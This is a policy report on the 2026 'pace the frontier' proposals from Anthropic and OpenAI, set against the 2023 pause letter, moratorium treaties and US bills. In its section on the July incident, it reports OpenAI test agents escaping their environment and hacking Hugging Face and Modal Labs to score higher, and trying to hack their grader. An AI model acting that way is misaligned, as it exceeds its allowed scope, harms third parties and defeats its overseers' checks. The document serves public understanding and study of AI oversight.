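# Pacing the frontier versus a pause: what the 2026 slowdown call asked AI labs to do

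## The events and terms behind the 2026 call

Pacing the frontier of artificial intelligence means slowing the improvement of the most capable AI models without stopping training or research. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to do this, and Sam Altman, head of its rival OpenAI, agreed the same day. The frontier is the highest general capability that AI has reached so far, and a frontier model is one at or near that level. A handful of companies build frontier models, including Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). People in the field call these companies labs.

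*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down now: AI had begun to speed up AI development, and in July a group of OpenAI's AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. Both reasons concern what labs do with models internally.

### The life of a frontier model

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns from a very large body of data. A language model does this by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of a text. After each batch of predictions, a program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the next batch slightly better. Pretraining uses large clusters of specialised chips for weeks or months. A lab can slow down by starting pretraining later or giving it less computing power.

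Pretraining produces a model that can continue almost any text but does not reliably follow instructions, so the lab trains it further to make it useful. The lab first shows the model examples of good answers, then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a grader (often another program) scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Labs use this method to produce agents, models that carry out a job over many steps by running code or operating other software. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction. Much of a lab's alignment work,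 the effort to make a model pursue what its developers intend, also happens at this stage, and a lab can slow down by giving that work more time.

The next stage is internal deployment, when the lab uses its own model inside the company. This can begin well before the public hears of the model. Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026 about their work with Claude Mythos Preview, and told the public about the model's abilities on 7 April, according to the timeline in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A lab that delays only a model's release can therefore still use the model in its own research. To slow down at this stage, the lab has to restrict how its staff use the model.

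Release gives customers access to the model through an app or a paid connection for software developers. Some labs instead publish the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run and alter a copy. Release is the only stage outsiders can easily observe, so a delay there is the easiest to verify. But for the reason just given, such a delay is a poor guide to how fast a lab is moving.

### Recursive self-improvement, partial and full

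Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the use of AI models, including models deployed internally, to build better ones, and it comes in degrees. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in June 2026, describes these degrees through a short history. In the chatbot years, from 2023, staff copied snippets of code out of a chat window. From 2025, coding agents wrote and edited whole files. By mid-2026, agents ran the code themselves and delegated hours of work to other agents. The furthest degree is full RSI, in which AI designs, builds and trains its own successor without human involvement. Anthropic wrote that it had not reached this point, and that full RSI was not inevitable but could arrive before most institutions were ready.

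Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before it released its programming tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity and that the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In the March poll, the median respondent guessed that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

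Besides writing code, researchers must decide which experiments to run and what the results mean, and the evidence that AI can do this is more mixed. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it speed up a small training program. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speedup by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. In another trial, agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

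The models' judgement lags behind. Anthropic asked various Claude models what they would have done next at 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone off on a detour. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. At 127 other moments, when the human had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

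Anthropic uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, to consider how much the missing judgement holds things back. The law says that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. Suppose AI does three quarters of the work eight times as fast and the last quarter doesn't change. The job then takes about 34% of the original time, which makes it just under three times as fast. However good the AI becomes at its three quarters, the job can never go more than four times as fast. Anthropic already has one such bottleneck, because its people cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it. The company answers sceptics by arguing that AI rarely advances through flashes of insight. It says most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude is good at.

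These are a company's figures about its own product, and only part of what they describe has been checked by an outsider. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had unusual access to the company and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. Mowshowitz, a writer who expects full RSI to go badly, adds that a naive extrapolation puts full RSI less than a year away.

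The assessment supports Amodei's first reason, with two reservations. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot retrace the reasoning. METR's comparison also dates the faster rate from October 2025, whereas Amodei wrote of a drastic change "since roughly this summer".

### The time horizon

The most familiar measure of this speed also comes from METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their colleagues at METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed people with the right expertise on a collection of mostly software tasks, then gave AI models the same tasks. They fitted a curve relating a model's chance of success to the time a person needs, and the horizon is where the curve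 crosses 50%. The horizon measures task difficulty, so a model with a ten-hour horizon may finish a ten-hour task in minutes, and it will fail at half of the tasks of that length.

In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of around 50 minutes. That figure had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, as METR (2026) noted when it revised the method in January. By 20 November 2026 the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They also found that public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

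A horizon that doubles every seven months grows a little over threefold in a year, while one that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold. As a rough guide, pacing that slowed the industry all the way back to the old seven-month trend would still leave models tripling their horizon every year, which fits Amodei's remark that progress "will still seem fast".

The growth rate is more robust than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The human times are least reliable for long tasks, because in the January revision METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated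 the rest.

A more serious doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America; the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data OpenAI and Google had released on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. The 3.6-month figure is therefore reliable for software tasks that a computer can mark, but much less reliable as a measure of how quickly AI is taking over research.

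### From the July break-in to the November essay

Amodei's second reason was a security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. On 16 July 2026, the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure and run the intrusion from start to finish. The agents had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the models and datasets it offers to the public.

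Five days later OpenAI admitted that the agents were its own. It had been running a security test on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, according to ITPro's *An 'unprecedented cyber incident'*. The agents escaped their locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on the test. Nobody had asked them to attack either company. Amodei adds that they tried to hack the grader and some sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. Reinforcement learning is known to have this kind of weakness, because it rewards the score and a model may learn to pursue it in ways its developers never wanted.

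The damage was small, but Altman called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, Axios reported. Amodei worried about the next such swarm. He wrote that within six to twelve months, more capable agents with the same faults might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. His forecast assumes that capability keeps climbing while alignment does not improve. The incident itself shows only that in mid-2026 a leading lab's agents would attack third parties to get a better score, and that the lab's test environment failed to contain them.

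The public argument over pacing then developed quickly.

- 28 July 2026: AI company employees published "Pacing the Frontier" (the July statement), which urged the US government to support an international effort to make a slowdown possible. More than 1,200 people signed, among them staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.
- The week of 7 September: an Anthropic researcher resigned in public and warned of possible doom. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, credits the resignation with carrying the safety debate to a wide audience.
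- 12 September: Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" (the September essay), with a three-step plan for slowing down and a dismissal of the pause that others had proposed in 2023.
- Within hours: Altman wrote that he agreed on the need "to pace the frontier", and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, which supplies Anthropic with data-centre capacity, wrote "Dario is right". The investor Chamath Palihapitiya objected that the essay was a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic.
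- 30 November: Amodei published a second part (the November essay), which Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported the same day. It outlined possible legislation and disclosed that Anthropic had put off the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks.

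## What the call asked for, clause by clause

The call to slow down came in four parts: the July statement, the September essay, Altman's response that month, and the November essay. They contain requests, promises and expressions of hope, which news reports tended not to distinguish. The distinction matters when judging whether a lab kept its word, because a lab that asks Congress to act has not promised to do anything itself.

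Five questions help to sort the texts, and a reader can put them to any proposal for slowing AI down.

1. What slows: releases, training, research, or the use of new models to build newer ones?
2. For how long?
3. What allows work to go on?
4. Who checks?
5. What happens if rivals do not follow?

### The July statement

The July statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has three short paragraphs. Its signers warned that the leading labs might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. They argued that society "may need the option to buy time", that competition keeps each company and country from slowing alone, and that nobody yet has the means to slow the whole frontier at once. Their only request was for the US government to support international work on the technical and governance tools needed to do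 this, so that the world could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The signers asked for the ability to slow down, not for a slowdown itself. They addressed the US government rather than their own employers, and they made no promises. Read literally, their request was to pace only automated development, in which AI does the research, and not AI research in general. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause" but would like the option of one, with a third party's support, if the time comes. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, quotes a letter in which Senator Bernie Sanders fairly described the request as one for "a pause button". Sanders then told Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta to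 pause AI development immediately, which goes well beyond what the signers wrote.

Semafor counted 1,224 signers in the first days, and the statement's website later listed 1,386. They included the chief scientists of OpenAI (Jakub Pachocki), Meta AI (Shengjia Zhao) and Thinking Machines (John Schulman). Shane Legg of Google DeepMind also signed, as did two chief executives, Amodei and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. Semafor reported that OpenAI and Anthropic backed the statement as companies too. Zuckerberg took the opposite side from his chief scientist, arguing that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, should not be "restricted to a few institutions".

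The signers did not all want the same thing. In comments on the website, Schulman hoped that labs would start designing slowdown mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved, while Sutskever thought the idea could work only internationally and that a bad version might make matters worse. Dean Ball, in remarks Mowshowitz collected, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". Drake Thomas of Anthropic put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at around 40%. In issue 467 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, Clark suggested that some levels of intelligence might be too dangerous to pursue for now.

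These people could all support a request for tools because it left open how much AI should slow down, and when. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Nolan that the public should take so much agreement among bitter rivals as a warning. He has a point, but the statement is useless as a standard of conduct because it is too open for any lab to comply with or violate.

### The September essay

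Less than seven weeks later, Amodei went further: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." The July signers had wanted the world to be able to slow down later, whereas Amodei wanted the companies to start slowing down now. He said pacing means that companies take "adequate time" to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so. He added that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

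He set out three steps, each with different people to carry it out.

- Embedded evaluators: each frontier company gives a team of outside assessors ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. A company can do this alone. Anthropic promised to do it immediately, and Amodei called on governments to make the other labs follow.
- Democratic coordination: frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". The companies have to act, but governments have to let them, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Amodei asked Washington for a narrow waiver and wrote that governments need only permit the talks, not join them, as Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reported.
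- Global coordination: the United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, gives Amodei's example of a starting point in everyone's interest, a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

Amodei noted that the steps need not happen in this order and that some might prove much harder than others. He also committed to some more firmly than others. He made a promise about evaluators and gave a date. He requested democratic coordination, partly from rivals and partly from Washington. He expressed a hope for global coordination, which he hedged with "attempt" and "to the extent this is possible".

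Anthropic's promise was about verification rather than speed. The essay's title, taken literally, might suggest that Anthropic would put off a training run that week, but none of the three steps committed Anthropic to train later, train less or release more slowly. Amodei called embedded evaluators the key to verifying "any pacing commitments". In September, they could confirm that Anthropic followed its existing safety practices, but there was no slowdown for them to confirm.

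Commentators noticed the gap. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, credited Anthropic with being the first lab to commit to measures without waiting for others, but judged the measures modest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was harsher. He accepted that Amodei was sincere and that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but he objected that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, through proposals that all benefit Anthropic and that Anthropic can revise whenever they hinder it.

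The charge that Anthropic can change its mind is plainly right about the evaluators, because a company can withdraw what it grants voluntarily. The charge is weaker against the plan as a whole, because Amodei asked governments to require evaluators at every frontier lab. Karpf replies that Amodei favours only rules that would make competitors copy what Anthropic already does. That may be true, but a rule can benefit the company that proposed it and still be a good rule.

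### What Altman agreed to

Altman's first reply was four sentences long. According to the text in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), he agreed on the need to pace and said that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks. He wrote "we will do the same" about independent evaluators with employee-like access, and promised to share more soon. His one specific commitment was again about checking. He did not mention coordination with other labs or countries, give a date, or name anything that OpenAI would do later or more slowly.

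The agreement was less sudden than it looked. Altman said on 29 July that he had discussed the "need" to slow down, Axios reported at the time. Four days before the September essay, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, hoped the industry would slow down.

Within two days of his first reply, Altman published a longer statement, which Kanchwala summarised in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. Like Amodei, he insisted that pacing does not mean stopping. He defined it as accepting a slower pace than would otherwise be possible, because safety work has real costs. He also disclosed that OpenAI now writes a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a given use, before any frontier reinforcement learning run that it expects to raise a model's capabilities meaningfully.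 Altman argued that the labs' earlier safety policies had concentrated on the deployment of finished models and paid too little attention to what happens during training.

This sets a more definite condition for continuing work than anything in Amodei's three steps, because it names a stage of development and a document that must exist before that stage begins. It is weaker on outside checks. OpenAI writes the safety case itself, and Kanchwala's account mentions no outsider with the power to reject one.

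The two men differed over the law. Amodei thought some kinds of coordination would need government support. Altman wrote that OpenAI did not have to wait for "an anti-trust exemption or legislation" before it began to earn the public's confidence. Both can be right, because a lab can write safety cases on its own but takes a legal risk if it agrees with a competitor on how fast to go. By 20 September, four consumers had sued, alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google had agreed to slow AI down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reported that both men's remarks about the waiver were part of the case.

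OpenAI has so far partly kept the promise Altman made in September on evaluators. It signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the arrangement fell short of employee-like access. He also noted that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which recommended similar steps for the whole industry, and did not mention Altman's promise.

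### The five principles of November

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned from coordination among companies to law and proposed that effective legislation on frontier AI should have at least five elements.

1. Risk assessment: labs must assess the dangers of their models, something Anthropic has long urged for models on commercial release.
2. Testing and auditing: labs must test their models and undergo audits.
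3. Embedded evaluators: labs must admit outside assessors with employee-like access, as Anthropic had chosen to do in September.
4. A speed limit to prevent full RSI: a lab must observe a waiting period after training a new frontier model before it uses the model to improve later ones.
5. Pacing the frontier: the law must also provide for slowing the advance of the frontier as a whole, the aim that gave both essays their title.

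Amodei added that a federal law should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed, and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm the company causes (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

These are requests to legislators. Amodei also described what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily, which included the first promises in the call to address speed. Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the company's commitment not to use a new model in research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" for the first 14 days after training it. The commitment covers only models that advance the frontier and only capabilities research, so Anthropic may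 use a new model for safety research from the first day. Amodei called the wait an experiment and a "first small step".

Häggström thought the 14-day wait was far too short. He had earlier compared the September plan to driving through fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, when he thought the only sane course was to stop the car. After seeing the 14-day figure, he wrote that he should have said 85 instead of 50. He assumed that once recursive self-improvement takes off, six more generations of Claude would come before AI reaches the level of capability that worries him, so the waits would total 84 days.

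In September Amodei wrote that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. He proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, a range that Parekh (2026), in *AI*, takes from a Reuters report. Over six generations this would add 360 to 540 days, or roughly 12 to 18 months, which is close to his target. The total above, for the wait that Anthropic has adopted, falls well short of it. Both totals overstate the delay's effect, because a lab can continue other research and keep working with older models while it waits.

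### Which answers were missing, and which arrived

The table puts the five questions to each text. Altman's column combines his two September statements.

| Question | July statement | September essay | Altman in September | November essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What slows? | Automated AI development, at some later date | The improvement of capabilities, with no particular activity named | OpenAI's progress, compared with the fastest it could manage | Pretraining of Anthropic's next model; use of new models in capabilities research |
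| For how long? | No period | No period, but a hoped-for gain of a year or two | No period | At least six weeks for pretraining; 14 days for new models at Anthropic, 60 to 90 in the proposed law |
| What allows work to go on? | No condition | "Adequate time" for safety work | A safety case before major reinforcement learning runs | The end of the waiting period; the proposed law adds risk assessments and tests |
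| Who checks? | Nobody yet, as the tools do not exist | Embedded evaluators | Independent evaluators | Evaluators already at work in Anthropic; auditors and evaluators under the proposed law |
| What if rivals do not follow? | An international effort, so that nobody has to slow alone | Anthropic admits evaluators anyway; the limits on progress depend on coordination | OpenAI begins without waiting for a law or a waiver | Anthropic's own measures go ahead; a law would bind its US rivals |

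In September, the call specified who would do the checking but included little about what should slow down or for how long. Both were set in November for two named activities, with the durations given in days and weeks. An outsider with access to Anthropic's records could now check whether the company kept its word, which the phrase "adequate time" would not have allowed.

People who use the word "slow" still measure it against different baselines, and a lab can't be held to the word until the baseline is specified. Amodei wrote of slowing the pace at which the labs now improve their models. Altman compares OpenAI's pace with the fastest it could manage. Ball, who signed in July, would accept progress much faster than today's as long as it stays below a runaway. If a lab's models were already improving twice as fast as a year before, the lab could speed up further and still be pacing by Altman's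 definition or Ball's.

The condition for continuing is the weakest part of the November commitments. As worded, Anthropic's waiting period ends after 14 days, so the lab could continue even if evaluators found something alarming, unless another rule stopped it. Altman's safety case is better designed in this respect because it makes the next step depend on an argument about safety. A law requiring risk assessments could close the gap, but only if it also specified which results would bar a lab from continuing.

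The difference between a 14-day wait and one of 60 to 90 days gives a rough idea of how much Amodei's plan depends on what rivals do. A lab can manage a two-week wait even if no other lab does the same. Amodei proposes requiring the longer wait by law, which would bind Anthropic's US competitors but not its rivals abroad. Those foreign rivals were the reason he had once rejected the whole idea.

### How Amodei's position moved during 2026

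In January, Amodei wrote that the idea of stopping "or even substantially slowing" AI was "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI was too simple, and that if the democracies slowed down by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries would carry on. He saw no way to enforce a deal that would make them stop. Puel describes the September essay as a reversal of this view.

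In June, Anthropic ended its essay on recursive self-improvement with a call for a slowdown, and Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) responded by examining whether labs could legally agree to one. On 10 June, Amodei renewed his argument that governments should be able to block frontier systems they judge too dangerous. The same day, a group of investors presented a plan to raise about $35 billion for more than a gigawatt of computing capacity for Anthropic, according to Tech Times' *Anthropic AI Safety Warning Meets $35B Compute Deal* (2026). On 27 July, Amodei called for "mandatory safety testing" and tighter controls on the chips that help China build powerful models, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). The July statement, which he signed, appeared the next day.

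Each of these steps still left slowing down to governments or to a later date. In September, after the summer's acceleration and the break-in at Hugging Face, Amodei argued for the first time that labs should slow down now. He still held the January argument about enforcement, and his caveats about global coordination stressed how hard it is to verify that other countries comply.

In November, Amodei still called "stopping or pausing AI development" both infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In January he had said that neither stopping nor substantially slowing could work, but the November statement no longer mentioned slowing. Anthropic's own six-week delay and two-week wait would hardly count as slowing substantially, so its conduct by then was compatible even with the January view. The law Amodei was asking for is harder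 to reconcile with that view.

By Mowshowitz's account, Amodei has replaced his old argument with the view that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. He supports three bills to that end and wants Washington to keep its export controls while it negotiates with Beijing about safety. For anyone who found him persuasive in January, the main question is how large the American lead is. The democracies can give up some of a large lead for safety, but if the lead is small, or if Chinese labs can close it without American chips, his January objection applies to his own proposal.

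Amodei also gave one condition under which Anthropic would take the option he rejects. He believes that AI can be built safely, and he wrote that if Anthropic "ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That promise is larger than any delay of weeks, but it depends entirely on what the company believes.

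## How pacing differs from the 2023 pause letter and from a moratorium

Since 2023, campaigners, researchers and politicians have proposed stops ranging from a six-month pause to a permanent ban. Unlike Anthropic's promise, these would not depend on one company's opinion of its own work. Most also set a level of capability that labs may not pass, which pacing does not, and the later ones state what must happen before anyone may pass it.

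### The letter of March 2023

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* is an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. It is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signers called on all AI labs to immediately pause the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange this quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The letter eventually drew 31,810 signatures, and the early signers included Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

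The signers of the 2023 letter wrote that they did not mean "a pause on AI development in general", only a step back from the race to ever larger and less predictable models. Labs could have gone on selling the models they had, buying chips and looking for better training methods. The letter asked for research to focus on making existing systems more accurate, interpretable and robust. Amodei's assurance that pacing does not mean halting technical progress therefore sets his position apart from the letter less than it seems to. The clearer difference is that the letter set a limit on how powerful new models could be, which his essays do not.

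The 2023 letter set a crude ceiling. In March 2023 OpenAI was the only company known to have a model as good as GPT-4, so its rivals could have kept training until they caught up. The letter gave no measure of "powerful", and before training a model, a lab can only estimate how capable it will be. Of the five questions, the letter gave definite answers to the first two, what stops and for how long, and it named governments as the fallback if labs refused. It called for a "verifiable" pause but did not say who would check or, as Fortune (2023) noted at the time, how anyone would verify it.

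The 2023 pause letter supported its case by quoting OpenAI, which had recently written that at some point it might be important for the most advanced labs "to agree to limit the rate of growth of compute" (computing power) used for new models. That proposal amounts to pacing, a term Altman endorsed three and a half years later. The letter replied, "We agree. That point is now," but asked labs to halt training of the most powerful systems rather than slow the growth of compute.

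No major lab announced a pause in response, and governments did not step in. Altman told an audience at MIT in April 2023 that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. He added that the company was doing other things on top of GPT-4 that also raised safety questions. OpenAI may therefore have done the main thing the letter asked for a while without meaning to, which suggests that even then a limit on new training runs covered only part of the work that raised safety questions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. He argued in *Time* that six months was far too short and that the world should shut down large training runs indefinitely. By the end of the six months, Anthropic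 had released Claude 2, Google had said that it was training Gemini, and Musk had launched his own AI company.

The reluctance was partly about rivals. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* collects more recent remarks by lab leaders. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too. In February Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms. Sanders's staff chose these quotations to support a bill, but the remarks fit the letter's history, in which the signers required all key actors to take part but had no way to bring them in.

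In autumn 2026, OpenAI did something close to what the 2023 letter had asked. Florida's attorney general, who was already suing the company over harm to children, asked a judge in September to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight. After that filing, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for OpenAI, said that it had stopped training its strongest models for now and would add further safeguards before starting again. This pause was in one respect better designed than the one proposed in 2023, because it was tied to safeguards instead of a fixed end date, but OpenAI would decide for itself when those safeguards were good enough.

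### From a period to a condition

The Future of Life Institute dropped the fixed period in its next major appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence, released in October 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, lasting until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". More than 134,000 people have signed, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field.

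The 2025 statement answers the third question, what allows work to go on, much better than the 2023 letter did, but it is weaker on the first. The 2023 letter named the next round of training runs, whereas the 2025 ban covers a kind of system that did not yet exist and that the statement does not define. A lab could endorse the statement and carry on as before, as long as it maintained that its next model would fall short of superintelligence. The statement also names nobody to judge whether a consensus exists. This vagueness is reasonable in a petition, which has to gather people who disagree on details, but a regulator could not enforce the ban as written.

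A draft treaty published the following month shows what enforcement might involve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. GPT-4's training run is usually estimated at about twenty times the upper limit, so the treaty would ban repeating that run.

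Limits like these depend on knowing where the chips are. Members would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a declared facility, where inspectors could check what it was running. The draft also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Otherwise, better methods would gradually let people build the same model with fewer operations, making the limit largely ineffective. Research is harder to monitor than chips because it may need only a few people and a small computer, so the draft relies on human sources, for example by interviewing researchers and protecting whistle-blowers. The restrictions would last until development could go ahead without catastrophic risk.

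The draft treaty covers the five questions more fully than any of the other proposals, which shows that a moratorium can have definite terms. It would also require the most, because it would end the frontier labs' main activity and could not start without an agreement between Washington and Beijing, which regard AI as a contest with each other. This report later discusses whether they could reach one.

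### Two bills in Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders has backed two moratorium proposals in 2026. He announced the first in March with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. According to WIBC's *Sanders and AOC Propose Nationwide AI Data Center Freeze*, it would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passes a comprehensive AI law that expressly lifts the ban. A draft from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes both the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement in its findings.

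Data centres are large and hard to hide, so compliance would be easy to check. However, the clause would affect the frontier indirectly. Labs could still use all the computing power they already had, make more efficient use of it, and use their newest models for AI research. A shortage of computing power would start to constrain labs only as they outgrew their existing sites.

The second bill deals with the models themselves. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled it on 23 September 2026, eleven days after Amodei's first essay. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. People who break the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty". The agency would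 monitor frontier systems throughout their lives and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Its rules would require a company to submit a plan before developing an advanced system and obtain approval before deploying it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

In the sponsors' summary, superintelligence includes AI far beyond human ability, but also a system that can "match" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This lower threshold is closer to what most people in the field call artificial general intelligence. Casar also pointed to a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call lists as the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive humans or to modify the system's own functions. OpenAI's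 agents tried to cheat their grader in July, and a strict regulator might conclude that some existing models already have one of these characteristics. A permanent ban would then cover much more than its name suggests.

The temporary pause has a different weakness. It would end once an agency exists and has written rules, even if no one has learned to make advanced AI safe. Strict rules would be a useful replacement for the pause, but lax rules written by a later administration would also end it.

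Several people who work at the labs support the bill. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". In September, the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress, and President Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Democrats have since won control of Congress, but Trump could still veto the bill. Casar also acknowledged an objection from some in the industry that a mandatory American pause without an international agreement would bind only Americans. The bill's sponsors would direct the government to seek such agreements and use export controls in the meantime.

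### The lawsuit of 12 November

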